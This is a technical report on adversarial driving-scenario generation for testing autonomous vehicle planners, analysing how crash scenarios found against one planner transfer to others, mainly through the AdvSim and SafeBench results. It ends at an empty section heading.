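# Do driving scenarios that break one autonomous vehicle planner break others? Transfer between planners and simulators, and the role of model access

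## Scenarios, access to the planner, and how transfer is measured

Adversarial scenario generation tests self-driving vehicles in simulation. A search program changes the motion of other road users, run after run, until the vehicle under test crashes. Developers want this because ordinary driving supplies few dangerous moments. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of less than 0.03 percent of driving time for safety-critical interactions.

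Testers often can't run the search on the system they care about. A company may keep its software private, the full system may be too slow to run inside a search, or the next version may not exist yet. Testers then search against a stand-in (another planner, a simplified model, an older release, or a simulator that needs less computing power) and hope that the crashes they find also happen with the target system. Researchers call it transfer when they do.

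In this report, a scenario is a road layout, the starting positions of everyone on it, and the motion or behaviour rule of every other road user over some seconds. The vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle, and the software that drives it is called the driving stack. The stack works in stages. Perception turns camera images or lidar returns (distances measured by laser) into objects with positions. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go in the next few seconds. The planner chooses a path and a speed for the ego vehicle, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data. An end-to-end model replaces the stages with one network trained to turn sensor input into a planned path, although many such networks still contain a recognisable planning part.

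### How the search works

Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, give the procedure in a form that most later work follows. Their program starts from a recorded traffic scene and picks a nearby vehicle to act as the adversary, the road user whose motion the search will alter. It assembles a set of paths that this vehicle could physically drive, using a bicycle model, which treats a car as one front and one rear wheel and computes its position, heading and speed from acceleration and curvature. Then the loop begins:

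1. Propose a change to the adversary's starting state, acceleration and curvature, and move the result to the nearest path in the plausible set.
2. Edit the recorded lidar data so that the adversary appears in its new place, with the right objects hidden behind it.
3. Run the driving stack on the edited data and collect its plan.
4. Score how dangerous the plan is.
5. Add the proposal and its score to the history, and use the history to choose the next proposal.

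After a fixed number of rounds, the program keeps the proposal with the highest score. Each round uses one query, meaning one run of the tested system on one candidate scenario.

The search needs a graded score because a yes-or-no collision result couldn't rank two near misses. Wang and colleagues therefore combine a collision term with the distance between the plan and the human driver's recorded trajectory, and optionally add penalties for lane violations and harsh manoeuvres. Other groups keep the loop but change what it searches over. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists searches through the internal codes of a learned traffic model and through diffusion models, which produce traffic by removing noise step by step.

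Test results depend heavily on whether the ego vehicle can respond as the scenario unfolds. Wang and colleagues tested in open loop. The stack received one second of lidar data and produced a five-second plan, which the program played out against the other vehicles' paths with no chance to replan. In closed loop, the ego vehicle carries out its plan, the simulation advances, and the planner runs again on the new situation. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses a typical closed-loop setup, with an ego vehicle under an independent planner, one generated adversary, background cars that follow a simple car-following formula, and pedestrians and other non-vehicles that replay a recording. A planner with a bad five-second plan may still recover in closed loop by correcting it after half a second, but it may also fail in ways that no single plan would reveal.

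A useful scenario must also be solvable, meaning that some physically possible driving would have avoided the collision. This matters especially for transfer, because an adversary that rams the ego vehicle from behind at full speed will hit nearly any planner. Its transfer rate would be close to perfect but would show nothing about the planners. A high transfer rate is therefore suspect if the study didn't filter out unsolvable scenarios. Wang and colleagues keep the human driver's recorded path free of the adversary, so at least one safe path exists. Seyam and colleagues look for an escape path from every attack and discard the attack if no path clears the adversary by four metres after a one-second reaction delay, which removed 15 percent of attacks.

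### Access to the planner, and access to the simulator

What a tester can do inside the loop depends on their access to the planner. With white-box access, the tester has the planner's weights and can compute gradients through it. A gradient gives the rate at which the danger score changes with each adjustable number in the scenario. Four adversaries with an acceleration and a steering value at each of eighty time steps have 640 such numbers, and a single backward computation gives the rate for all of them. With black-box access, the tester can run the system on chosen inputs but record only what it does, so they have to query it repeatedly to find which changes raise the danger score. With gray-box access, the tester has the source code, one module, or some intermediate signals, but not the whole system.

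Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), who attack the prediction stage of driving systems, write that black-box searches need no gradients but can be slow and unreliable, while white-box attacks generally work but require access to the model. When intellectual property restrictions prevent that access, the search can use a surrogate model in place of the target.

Papers use "black-box" in different senses, which causes confusion when one compares them. Wang and colleagues use it for a system they can query, and their method consists of querying it. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) use it for an attacker who has no queries and must prepare everything on a surrogate before trying it on the target. A tester without queries has to rely on transfer, while one with plenty of queries can search against the target directly and may never need it. In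 this text, black-box access includes queries unless stated otherwise.

The gradient has to pass through the simulator as well as the planner, so access to the planner does not guarantee that the gradient can be computed. The adversary's controls determine its position, and the simulator renders an observation from the vehicles' positions. The planner turns that observation into the ego vehicle's action, which leads to new positions and a danger score. If any of these steps cannot be differentiated, no gradient passes along that route.

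*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) tested two neural-network planners in the CARLA driving simulator, with access to the weights of both. AIM-BEV takes a top-down grid of the road as input, and a differentiable program can draw that grid, so gradients can flow through the entire chain. TransFuser takes camera images and lidar from CARLA's graphics engine, which is not differentiable, so white-box access did not give a usable gradient of the danger score through this planner. *KING* got around this by splitting the gradient into a direct and an indirect path and keeping only the direct one. The direct path runs only through vehicle motion, computed with a bicycle model in place of CARLA's physics, and captures how the adversary's steering moves it nearer to the ego vehicle. The indirect path runs through the renderer and the planner, and captures how the ego vehicle would change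 its driving in response.

For a planner that works from video, computing time is as much an obstacle as the mathematics. Seyam and colleagues put the rendering time for one scene at about 1.4 GPU-hours and the number of renders per attack at around sixty, without differentiating the renderer. They kept the renderer out of the search by copying the target's planning head (the last part of the network, which outputs the path) and feeding it object positions through a small trained adapter. Although they had all of the target's weights, they in effect searched with gray-box access.

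Conversely, a differentiable simulator such as Waymax supplies no gradient through a planner whose weights are secret. Even with an open planner, some of Waymax's derivatives are useless, as Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool (2024) point out in *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation*. Future vehicle positions have zero derivative with respect to traffic lights, because the motion equations do not contain the lights, and Waymax's collision metric is a yes-or-no value with no useful slope. The researchers did find the derivative of a vehicle's future position with respect to its own actions meaningful, and the direct path in KING relies on this derivative.

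### What exactly carries over

Papers on transfer differ in what they transfer. The simplest object is a fixed trajectory. The tester finds an adversary path that crashes the source planner (the one used in the search), saves it as a list of positions and times, and replays it against the target planner. Replay takes little compute and is exactly repeatable, but the adversary cannot adjust to the target's timing, so the test can understate the target's weakness or suggest one that does not exist. If the target drives a little slower and reaches the junction a second late, the adversary may cross an empty road, and the scenario looks harmless although a small shift would have made it dangerous. Or the adversary may hit a vehicle that any human driver would have noticed and braked for. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) measured this second effect with ordinary recorded traffic. Once the tested vehicle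 departed from the recording, replayed traffic produced many collisions, while learned traffic models that can react produced far fewer.

A reacting adversary avoids the timing problem. The tester transfers a behaviour rule, usually a trained network, that chooses the adversary's next move from the current state of the road. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained such a network against one planner and then used it to control the traffic around each of seven planners. However, no two targets face the same motions, so a difference between their collision rates reflects both the planners' weaknesses and how well the adversary happened to adapt to each planner.

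Search effort can also carry over even where no finished scenario does. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDiffuser*, separate a large model of plausible traffic from a small model that predicts which traffic will cause a collision, and for a new target they retune only the small one on a few warm-up runs. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, work out the idea in statistical terms. They begin with a library of critical scenarios computed on a surrogate. For each scenario x they define the error of the surrogate as

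f(x) = P(accident of the real vehicle in x) − P(accident of the surrogate in x).

Each test of the real vehicle gives one observation of f. The program then estimates f for untested scenarios with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that interpolates between observations and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. It corrects the surrogate by that estimate, rebuilds the library, and picks the next test that should improve the evaluation most. In a study of cars cutting in front of the test vehicle, with 3,420 discretised scenarios, Feng and colleagues report that the correction made evaluation roughly 10 to 100 times faster than with the uncorrected library. This kind of transfer requires some queries to the target to make the correction, whereas replaying a fixed trajectory requires them only at the end, to check the result.

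### Measuring transfer

A collision rate on transferred scenarios is hard to interpret without knowing how often the target planner crashes anyway. The base collision rate is the share of unmodified scenarios in which a planner collides. It ranged from 8.5 to 20.4 percent across the four systems that Wang and colleagues studied. The excess collision rate is the planner's collision rate on adversarial scenarios minus its base rate. The retained share is the effect of transferred scenarios on a target divided by the effect of scenarios made for that target.

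An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. A tester finds 200 scenarios by searching against planner A, and A collides in 80 of them. The tester then replays all 200 on planners B and C. For comparison, the tester also runs a new search of the same size against each of those two planners.

| | Planner B | Planner C |
|---|---|---|
| Base collision rate | 10% | 18% |
| Collision rate on scenarios made for A | 19% | 22% |
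| Excess from transferred scenarios | 9 points | 4 points |
| Collision rate on scenarios made for this planner | 40% | 38% |
| Excess from its own scenarios | 30 points | 20 points |
| Retained share | 30% | 20% |

A's scenarios hurt C more than B by the raw figure, 22 percent against 19, but by excess they hurt B more than twice as much as C. The transferred scenarios may not have affected C, because the sample is small: if we treat the runs as independent, the standard error on C's 4-point excess is also about 4 points.

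The same reversal appears in published data. Nie and colleagues scored planners on a 100-point driving scale in normal and adversarial traffic. The rule-based planner IDM+MOBIL had the lowest score under attack, 53.21, but it had scored only 55.64 in normal traffic, a drop of 2.43 points. Plan-R1, the planner used to train the adversary, lost the most, 4.15 points, but still scored 71.71 under attack.

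The retained share can be misleading because its denominator depends on how good the search against the target was, so a weak search makes transfer look impressive. It is negative when the target crashes less on transferred scenarios than on the originals, which happens in two cells of the transfer matrix that Wang and colleagues published. The share can also be calculated from effects other than the collision rate on the attacks. Seyam and colleagues retrained planners on adversarial scenes and measured the improvement. DiffusionDrive gained 18.3 points from scenes made against itself and 6.7 from scenes made against another planner, so the retained share of 37 percent refers to training benefit rather than damage.

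The collision rate also depends on which scenarios are counted. Planner B crashed in 38 of the 200 scenarios, an overall rate of 19 percent. If 30 of those crashes were among the 80 scenarios that had broken A, B's conditional rate, counted over only those 80, is 37.5 percent. The conditional rate estimates how likely a crash found on the stand-in is to recur on the target, and the overall rate estimates how dangerous the full set is for the target. *Challenger* (2025), which tests camera-based end-to-end models, reports the conditional rate, because it runs the other models only on scenes in which the surrogate failed at least once.

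Selecting scenes this way also shifts the baseline, because scenes that broke A may have been harder from the start, with heavier traffic or worse junctions. If B already crashed in 13 of those 80 scenes before anyone modified them, the proper base rate is 16 percent, not 10, and the conditional excess is about 21 points, not 27.5. Neither version of the rate counts the target's crashes in scenarios that the search on the stand-in never proposed. Feng and colleagues call critical scenarios that are missing from the library underweight scenarios, and only tests outside the library can find them.

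### Why an attack on one model works on another

Demontis and colleagues offer the clearest account of why transfer happens. They studied classifiers of handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, not vehicles, but the algebra is general. Let x be the list of numbers that describes a scenario, ℓ(x) the danger score for the target, and ℓ̂(x) the score for the surrogate. For a small change δ, the target's score is approximately

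ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient and the dot is the inner product. The tester cannot compute ∇ℓ, so the tester takes a step of length ε in the direction that raises the surrogate's score fastest:

δ = ε ∇ℓ̂(x) / ‖∇ℓ̂(x)‖.

Put the step into the first formula and the target's score rises by

Δℓ ≈ ε ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ cos θ,

with θ the angle between the two gradients. With white-box access to the target, the tester would have stepped along ∇ℓ itself and gained ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖. The ratio of the two gains is cos θ, the alignment of surrogate and target, and it plays the part of a retained share. The other factor, ‖∇ℓ(x)‖, is the target's own sensitivity and has nothing to do with the surrogate.

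Take a scenario with two adjustable numbers, in comparable units: how hard the adversary brakes, and how far it drifts towards the ego vehicle's lane. Let the surrogate's gradient be (3, 4), which has length 5, so the tester steps in the direction (0.6, 0.8). With ε = 0.1:

- A target with gradient (4, 3) gains 0.1 × (4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8) = 0.48. Its own best attack would have gained 0.50, so the step keeps 96 percent of the possible effect.
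- A target with gradient (12, −5) is highly sensitive to braking, but becomes safer when the adversary drifts, perhaps because it yields early to a car that is cutting in. It gains 0.1 × (7.2 − 4) = 0.32 out of a possible 1.30, or 25 percent.
- A target with gradient (0.6, 0.8) aligns perfectly with the surrogate and keeps 100 percent, which comes to a gain of only 0.10.

Damage to the poorly aligned target is three times the damage to the perfectly aligned one. Damage and retained share are separate quantities, and a robust planner can have a high retained share even when the damage is very small.

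Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the surrogate. If retraining the surrogate on fresh data from the same source moves the peaks of ℓ̂, then an attack tuned to one peak relies on a feature of that particular training set. Simpler, smoother surrogates vary less and, in their analysis, typically make better stand-ins for the target.

For driving scenarios, all of this holds only near the starting point. The linear formula requires small changes or a nearly linear loss function, but adversaries in traffic move by metres. A planner that picks among candidate manoeuvres can switch from braking to changing lane when the adversary shifts by about ten centimetres, which makes the danger score jump. Wang and colleagues found that the score in their tests was "not smooth" in the perturbation. They think this is why methods that estimate gradients did worse there than Bayesian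 optimization, which fits a statistical model to past scores. Closed-loop testing makes the problem worse because the ego vehicle's reaction at each step alters every later step. The gradient becomes a long product of derivatives, and Nachkov and colleagues note that such products may vanish or explode. Even if two planners' gradients agree at the start of a scenario, the vehicles they control can be in different lanes three seconds later.

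Still, the split into direct and indirect paths suggests why traffic manoeuvres might transfer better than one would expect from the alignment of two networks. The direct part of the gradient depends on where the ego vehicle is, regardless of the weights that put it there. Two planners that both hold their lane at the same speed occupy about the same place, so an adversary that steers for that place endangers both. A perturbation of camera pixels has no direct part because it works only through the network. *Off the Rails* (2026) optimised pixel patterns on each of four end-to-end planners and tried them on the other three. It found almost no transfer between different architectures and partial transfer within one family.

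## AdvSim: four lidar driving systems tested on each other's scenarios

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Uber's self-driving unit and the University of Toronto, built AdvSim in 2021. They ran a separate search against each of four driving systems, then tested each set of scenarios on all four, which produced an early full transfer matrix for driving scenarios. They also reported how often each system collides in the unmodified scenes. Subtracting those base rates reduces the apparent transfer in every case and eliminates it in some. Later studies of trained adversaries use AdvSim as a baseline.

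### From a recorded drive to an adversarial scene

The scenes come from UrbanScenarios, a set of 5,000 recorded drives of 25 seconds each from several North American cities. Most of a drive is uneventful, so Wang and colleagues kept only the six seconds of each recording in which the ego vehicle interacted most with other road users. To find them, they sampled 100 paths for each manoeuvre open to the ego vehicle and counted how many would have led to a collision. That left 3,953 scenes for training and 409 for testing.

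In the main experiments, the search alters one vehicle, normally the one closest to the ego vehicle. It can shift the vehicle's starting position by up to 5 metres along each axis, its speed by up to 5 metres per second and its heading by up to 45 degrees. A bicycle model then computes the rest of the path. The search draws 200,000 candidate paths and discards those that leave the road, hit another road user or would hit the ego vehicle if it followed the path its human driver took. If fewer than 100 remain, the search tries the next closest vehicle.

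A simulator called LiDARsim edits the lidar recording to match the vehicle's altered path. It deletes the laser returns from the vehicle's old position, fills the gap with the background the laser would have reached, and inserts a vehicle model at the new position. The stack that runs on the edited recording can fail in ways that don't involve the altered vehicle. In one published example, the search changes the path of a bus, and the ego vehicle plans a path that hits a crossing pedestrian.

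The loss that the search tries to raise is

L = ℓ_IL + Σₜ ℓ_col(t),

where ℓ_IL is the distance from the human driver's path and ℓ_col(t) the collision cost at each moment of the plan. Against P3, one of the four systems, the imitation term alone produced collisions in 14.8 percent of scenes, the collision term alone in 30.6 percent, and the two together in 32.0 percent. Simply minimising the distance to the ego vehicle, an objective from earlier work, reached 13.5 percent.

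For the search itself, Wang and colleagues mostly used Bayesian optimization with 75 queries per scene. The first 20 give a Gaussian process enough data to predict the loss of untried perturbations. After that the program picks the perturbation δ with the highest value of

a(δ) = μ(δ) + 3σ(δ),

where μ is the predicted loss and σ the uncertainty of the prediction. Suppose one perturbation has a predicted loss of 5 with uncertainty 0.5, and another a predicted loss of 4 with uncertainty 1.5. They score 6.5 and 8.5, so the program tries the second. Its expected loss is lower, but the model knows less about it and it could turn out far more dangerous.

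### The four systems

Imitation learning (IL) is the simplest. A network turns lidar and map features directly into future positions for the ego vehicle, and is trained to minimise the distance between those positions and a human driver's.

The other three sample many possible paths and choose the one with the lowest cost, but they compute that cost differently. In NMP, which Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021) describe in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, a network assigns a cost to every place around the car at each future moment. The same network learns to detect and forecast other vehicles, but only as an extra training task, so the planner may ignore a vehicle that the network has detected.

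PLT comes from *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* by Sadat, Ren and colleagues (2019). Engineers wrote its cost function by hand, with terms for overlap with another road user's predicted path, following distance, lane boundaries, speed and comfort. Training sets only the weights on these terms. A separately trained network supplies the detected objects and predicted paths that PLT needs as input.

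P3, from *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* by Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), predicts the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will occupy each small patch of ground, at half-second steps over five seconds. It plans with these probabilities instead of a list of detected objects, and penalizes a path more when the probabilities along it are higher. Because P3 applies no detection threshold, a partly seen object still adds to the penalty.

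Each system drove in open loop, making one five-second plan per scene. On the 409 unmodified scenes, 20.4 percent of IL's plans collided, 14.5 percent of NMP's, 12.1 percent of PLT's and 8.5 percent of P3's. These rates are high partly because the researchers had selected busy moments. On a larger set of smooth manual driving, Sadat, Casas and colleagues had measured 12.3 percent (IL), 5.2 percent (NMP), 2.9 percent (PLT) and 1.8 percent (P3) for systems with the same four designs.

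### The transfer matrix

Rows show the system the search ran against, and columns show the system that then drove in the resulting scenes. Entries are the percentage of scenes with a collision within five seconds.

| Scenarios found against | P3 | PLT | NMP | IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 32.0 | 22.2 | 24.2 | 26.4 |
| PLT | 13.1 | 31.6 | 21.5 | 21.2 |
| NMP | 14.0 | 14.5 | 42.2 | 24.9 |
| IL | 6.8 | 9.5 | 17.1 | 25.2 |
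| Unmodified scenes | 8.5 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 20.4 |

Read without its last row, the IL column suggests that almost anything transfers to IL, since every set of scenarios makes it crash in more than a fifth of scenes. But IL crashes in a fifth of scenes anyway. The next table subtracts each system's base rate and adds a standard error in brackets. For a collision rate p on adversarial scenes and a base rate p₀, both on 409 scenes, the standard error of the difference is

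√[(p(1 − p) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / 409].

| Excess, in points | P3 | PLT | NMP | IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found against P3 | +23.5 (2.7) | +10.1 (2.6) | +9.7 (2.7) | +6.0 (3.0) |
| Found against PLT | +4.6 (2.2) | +19.5 (2.8) | +7.0 (2.7) | +0.8 (2.8) |
| Found against NMP | +5.5 (2.2) | +2.4 (2.4) | +27.7 (3.0) | +4.5 (2.9) |
| Found against IL | −1.7 (1.9) | −2.6 (2.2) | +2.6 (2.5) | +4.8 (2.9) |

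The formula treats the two runs as independent samples, although they use the same scenes. A paired comparison, which counts the scenes that changed from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe, would probably give smaller errors, but Wang and colleagues don't publish those counts. More recent work reports paired differences. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, a reactive planner fails in 8 percent of generated scenarios and 1 percent of the originals, a difference of 7 points with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 12.

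Even with the cruder standard errors, a tailored search has a clear effect on NMP, PLT and P3, and scenarios made for another system have a much smaller one. On PLT, scenarios from P3 have 52 percent of the effect of PLT's own, and those from NMP have 12 percent. On NMP, the figures are 35 percent for scenarios from P3, 25 percent for PLT and 9 percent for IL. Six of the twelve off-diagonal cells exceed two standard errors, and three of those are in the P3 row.

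The retained share is unreliable for IL. Scenarios built against P3 hurt IL by 6.0 points and those built against IL itself hurt it by 4.8, which gives a share of 125 percent. The 1.2-point gap is well within the noise, so it isn't evidence that P3 is a better stand-in for IL than IL itself. The search against IL also had so little effect that the share's denominator is very small.

In scenarios found against IL, the rates for PLT and P3 are 2.6 and 1.7 points below their base rates. Neither drop is much more than one standard error from zero, so it is safer to conclude that the scenarios don't transfer than that they protect the other planners. A small real drop would not be surprising, though, because the scenes were chosen for being tense already, and a search that moves a vehicle to cause trouble for IL can also move it out of PLT's way.

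A second matrix in the supplement gives the distance between the plan and the human driver's path after five seconds. PLT's plans end 5.10 metres from the human path on unmodified scenes, 5.23 metres on P3's scenarios and 7.32 metres on scenarios made for PLT. P3's scenarios added 10.1 points to PLT's collision rate but, on average, moved its plans hardly any further from the human path. In those scenarios the adversary probably drove into space that PLT was going to use anyway, whereas the search against PLT itself also found ways to disrupt its planning. This fits the split into a direct path through vehicle positions and an indirect path through the network, with the part that depends on positions transferring between planners. However, an average can hide large shifts in a few scenes, and the distance is a poor guide to safety. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), retraining a camera-based planner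 cut its closed-loop collision rate from 52.7 to 28.2 percent even though its plans moved further from the recorded paths.

### Do scenarios from a more robust system transfer better?

Wang and colleagues observe that scenarios found against P3, which they call the more robust system, "have stronger transferability". After the base-rate correction, P3's scenarios still degrade each of the other three systems more than any other transferred set does. But the margins over the runner-up are 1.5 points on IL, 2.7 on NMP and 7.7 on PLT, with standard errors of about 3 points each, so only the PLT margin is clearly more than noise.

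The evidence is weaker for a general rule that testers should search against the most robust planner available. PLT has a lower base rate than NMP and held up better against the scenarios generated against it. Yet on the two systems where both can be compared, NMP's scenarios had a slightly larger effect (4.5 points versus 0.8 on IL, and 5.5 versus 4.6 on P3). These differences are too small to show that searching against a less robust planner works better, but they don't support the general rule either.

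The robustness ranking also depends on how robustness is defined. Wang and colleagues cite the collision rate on unmodified scenes, where P3 is best and IL worst. If robustness means resistance to a tailored attack, IL is the most robust of the four systems, although its scenarios transfer worst. Its collision rate rose by 4.8 points under attack, compared with 19.5 for PLT, 23.5 for P3 and 27.7 for NMP.

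Shared parts could also explain why PLT retains 52 percent from P3, since the version of PLT in these experiments uses the same perception backbone as P3. But P3 retains only 20 percent from PLT, and similarity alone should make transfer about equal in both directions. In the linear formula of Demontis and colleagues, for example, the retained share is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is the same whichever system serves as the surrogate. The gap of 32 points is about twice its standard error. Perhaps a search against a system that rarely crashes has to find traffic that is difficult for any system, while a search against a weaker one can succeed by exploiting flaws specific to that system. Four systems are too few to test this explanation.

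Retraining also tests transfer, from an old version of a system to a new one. Wang and colleagues trained P3 further on adversarial scenes, and its collision rate on scenarios made for P3 fell from 32.0 to 17.7 percent. Its base rate fell from 8.5 to 7.3 percent, so the excess over the base rate dropped from 23.5 to 10.4 points. On scenarios made for NMP, the collision rate fell from 14.0 to 11.6 percent, but half of that drop reflects the lower base rate, and the excess fell only from 5.5 to 4.3 points. The training mostly reduced the weaknesses it had targeted. The published rates appear to come from the original scenarios rather than from a new search against the retrained system, which could well find more failures.

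### What black-box search costs

To see how many queries a black-box search needs, Wang and colleagues compared five search algorithms on P3. The GPU time is per scene.

| Algorithm | Queries | GPU-hours | Collision rate | Excess over 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | 75 | 0.06 | 28.5% | 20.0 |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 1.33 | 23.3% | 14.8 |
| NES (gradient estimation) | 400 | 0.33 | 19.1% | 10.6 |
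| Random search | 100 | 0.08 | 14.7% | 6.2 |
| Bandit-TD (gradient estimation) | 100 | 0.08 | 14.6% | 6.1 |

The paper gives 32.0 percent elsewhere for what seems to be the same Bayesian optimization run, with every other metric identical, so one of the two figures is probably an error. The ranking is the same with either figure. The genetic algorithm, which runs for 50 generations of 32 candidates, used 21 times as many queries as Bayesian optimization and still found fewer collisions.

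A query took about three GPU-seconds, so a Bayesian search over all 409 scenes would take about 25 GPU-hours, and the genetic algorithm about 540. A tester who can query the target therefore has little reason to rely on transfer. Replaying P3's scenarios on PLT takes one query per scene and yields an excess of 10.1 points. Another 74 queries per scene, which take under four GPU-minutes, would nearly double the excess to 19.5 points. Transfer compares better with direct search when the tester lacks a good search algorithm. NMP's scenarios made P3 crash in 14.0 percent of scenes, about as often as 100 queries of random search did.

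Altering more vehicles doesn't always help a black-box search cause collisions. P3's collision rate rose from 32.0 to 33.5 percent when Wang and colleagues let the search alter two vehicles instead of one, but fell to 26.9 percent with five. With more vehicles, the search has more values to set, and physically plausible combinations become harder to find.

Closed-loop searches can also succeed with tens of queries, at least for small problems. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) varied the speeds of two cars and the gap between them in a highway scenario. A full grid took 1,331 simulations, while Bayesian optimization typically found the planner's two kinds of failure in fewer than 100. A greedier rule for choosing the next query missed one kind in up to five of ten runs. AdvSim keeps only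 the worst perturbation for each scene, so its collision rates can't show how many kinds of failure the search missed.

AdvSim's queries take little computation, largely because the test is open loop. The ego vehicle's path during the one second of lidar input is fixed, so the program can compute the background once and reuse it for every perturbation. A closed-loop simulator has to compute a new scene at every step. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that the nuPlan simulator takes 27 seconds to simulate 15 seconds of traffic on one processor core, even with a simple car-following planner. At that speed, 75 queries take 34 minutes per scene, and 1,600 take half a day. The faster simulator in the same comparison needs under two seconds per run. Simulating sensor data adds more computation, and Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) write in *Beyond Infraction Scores* that simulators based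 on neural rendering still need too much of it for the repeated runs their method requires.

### How far the figures reach

Most of the collisions in the matrix come late in the plan, when a moving car would already have replanned many times. P3 collides in 32.0 percent of scenes on its own scenarios, but in only 3.9 percent within the first three seconds. For PLT the figures are 31.6 and 5.5 percent. When Sadat, Casas and colleagues ran a small closed-loop test of P3, the system made a new plan every tenth of a second, or about thirty plans in three seconds. Because the matrix was run in open loop, many of its collisions come from plans that no vehicle would have carried out to the end. Nobody ran it in closed loop, so it is unknown whether replanning would prevent more of the collisions on transferred scenarios or on tailored ones.

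Evidence from newer systems gives only loose guidance. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different group from AdvSim's, studied how well scores on one benchmark predict scores on another. Across eight planners, the open-loop collision score had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop driving score. But the planners' collision scores barely varied, ranging from 97.8 to 99.5 out of 100, and the driving score also penalises slow progress. AdvSim's collision rates differ far more than these collision scores.

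All four systems also come from one research group. The papers on NMP, PLT, P3 and AdvSim share several authors, and three of the systems choose the best-scoring path from a set of sampled ones. Planners from separate companies probably have less in common, so the matrix may overstate how well scenarios would transfer between them. Outsiders can't easily check this because the researchers used in-house driving data.

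The systems date from 2020 or earlier, so their collision rates are out of date. Such rates also depend heavily on the tester's settings. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, raising one severity constant for a braking car ahead increased the failure rates of two recent learned planners, Flow Planner from 14 to 57 percent and Diffusion Planner from 9 to 28 percent.

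## SafeBench and ScenePilot: one set of scenarios replayed on many controllers

The AdvSim matrix needed a separate search for every system in it. A design with fewer searches runs one search against one or a few controllers, keeps the scenarios that cause the most crashes, and tests every other system on that same set. Benchmarks use this design because a fair comparison requires the same scenarios for every system. The resulting collision rates are often very high, even for systems that were not used in the search, but they partly reflect how the testers chose the scenarios, so they are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem.

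### How SafeBench built its set

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *SafeBench*, assembled such a set in the CARLA simulator. They took eight situations from the US road-safety agency's list of what typically precedes a crash:

- Straight Obstacle and Turning Obstacle: a pedestrian or cyclist appears in front of the ego vehicle, on a straight road or during a turn.
- Lane Changing: the ego vehicle must overtake a slow car while another car drives in the next lane.
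- Vehicle Passing: it must go around a blockage through oncoming traffic.
- Red-light Running, Unprotected Left-turn, Right-turn and Crossing Negotiation: it meets a crossing or oncoming car at a junction.

Four black-box generators produced scenarios for each of the ten routes in each situation. Learning-to-collide adjusts the starting poses of other road users, and AdvSim perturbs their paths by Bayesian optimization. Carla Scenario Generator tries a grid of parameter values under hand-written rules. Adversarial Trajectory Optimization moves a swarm of candidate paths towards the most dangerous ones, subject to physical constraints.

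Xu and colleagues trained eleven drivers by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards over many trial drives. They differ in training algorithm (DDPG, SAC, TD3 or PPO) and in input. The simplest input is four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the forward speed, the turning rate, and a signal for a vehicle ahead. The richer inputs add directions, a top-down image or a camera image. All the drivers trained on ordinary traffic in one CARLA town. Generators that needed a driver to search against used a surrogate, a SAC driver with the four-number input that differed from the tested SAC driver only in its random seed.

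The generators produced 3,140 scenarios. Xu and colleagues ran them all on the four drivers that take the four-number input and kept the 2,352 (75 percent) in which at least two of the four collided.

### Some situations transfer better than others

Xu and colleagues conclude that some scenarios transfer better than others, and the share they kept does vary widely by situation. They also publish the surrogate's collision rate before and after selection. The last two columns below, calculated from those rates, show the share of scenarios that crashed at least two of the four drivers, separately for scenarios that did and did not crash the surrogate.

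| Situation | Generated | Kept | Kept, if the surrogate crashed | Kept, if the surrogate survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight Obstacle | 400 | 57% | 89% | 19% |
| Turning Obstacle | 400 | 41% | 73% | 23% |
| Lane Changing | 390 | >99% | >99% | 100% |
| Vehicle Passing | 390 | >99% | >99% | 100% |
| Red-light Running | 390 | 74% | 98% | 20% |
| Unprotected Left-turn | 390 | 82% | 98% | 30% |
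| Right-turn | 390 | 73% | 91% | 52% |
| Crossing Negotiation | 390 | 75% | 98% | 31% |
| All | 3,140 | 75% | 95% | 41% |

Lane Changing and Vehicle Passing have the highest transfer by the published measure, but the search explains little of this. The surrogate survived 170 of the Lane Changing scenarios, and all 170 still crashed at least two of the four drivers. These drivers apparently can't handle the situation, regardless of what the search changes. Red-light Running gives much better evidence of transfer. Scenarios that crashed the surrogate had a 98 percent chance of crashing at least two other drivers, compared with 20 percent for those it survived. However, one of the four drivers is nearly identical to the surrogate, so when the surrogate crashed, often only one more driver had to crash to reach two.

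The same split changes the comparison of generators. Among scenarios that crashed the surrogate, 94 to 97 percent passed selection for each of the four generators. Xu and colleagues name Carla Scenario Generator the best for transfer because 85.5 percent of its scenarios passed overall, against 60.1 percent for Learning-to-collide. That lead comes from scenarios that the surrogate survived, of which 62 percent passed, compared with 27 percent for Learning-to-collide. Carla Scenario Generator's hand-written rules seem to produce situations that are hard for these drivers in general.

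### Collision rates on the kept scenarios

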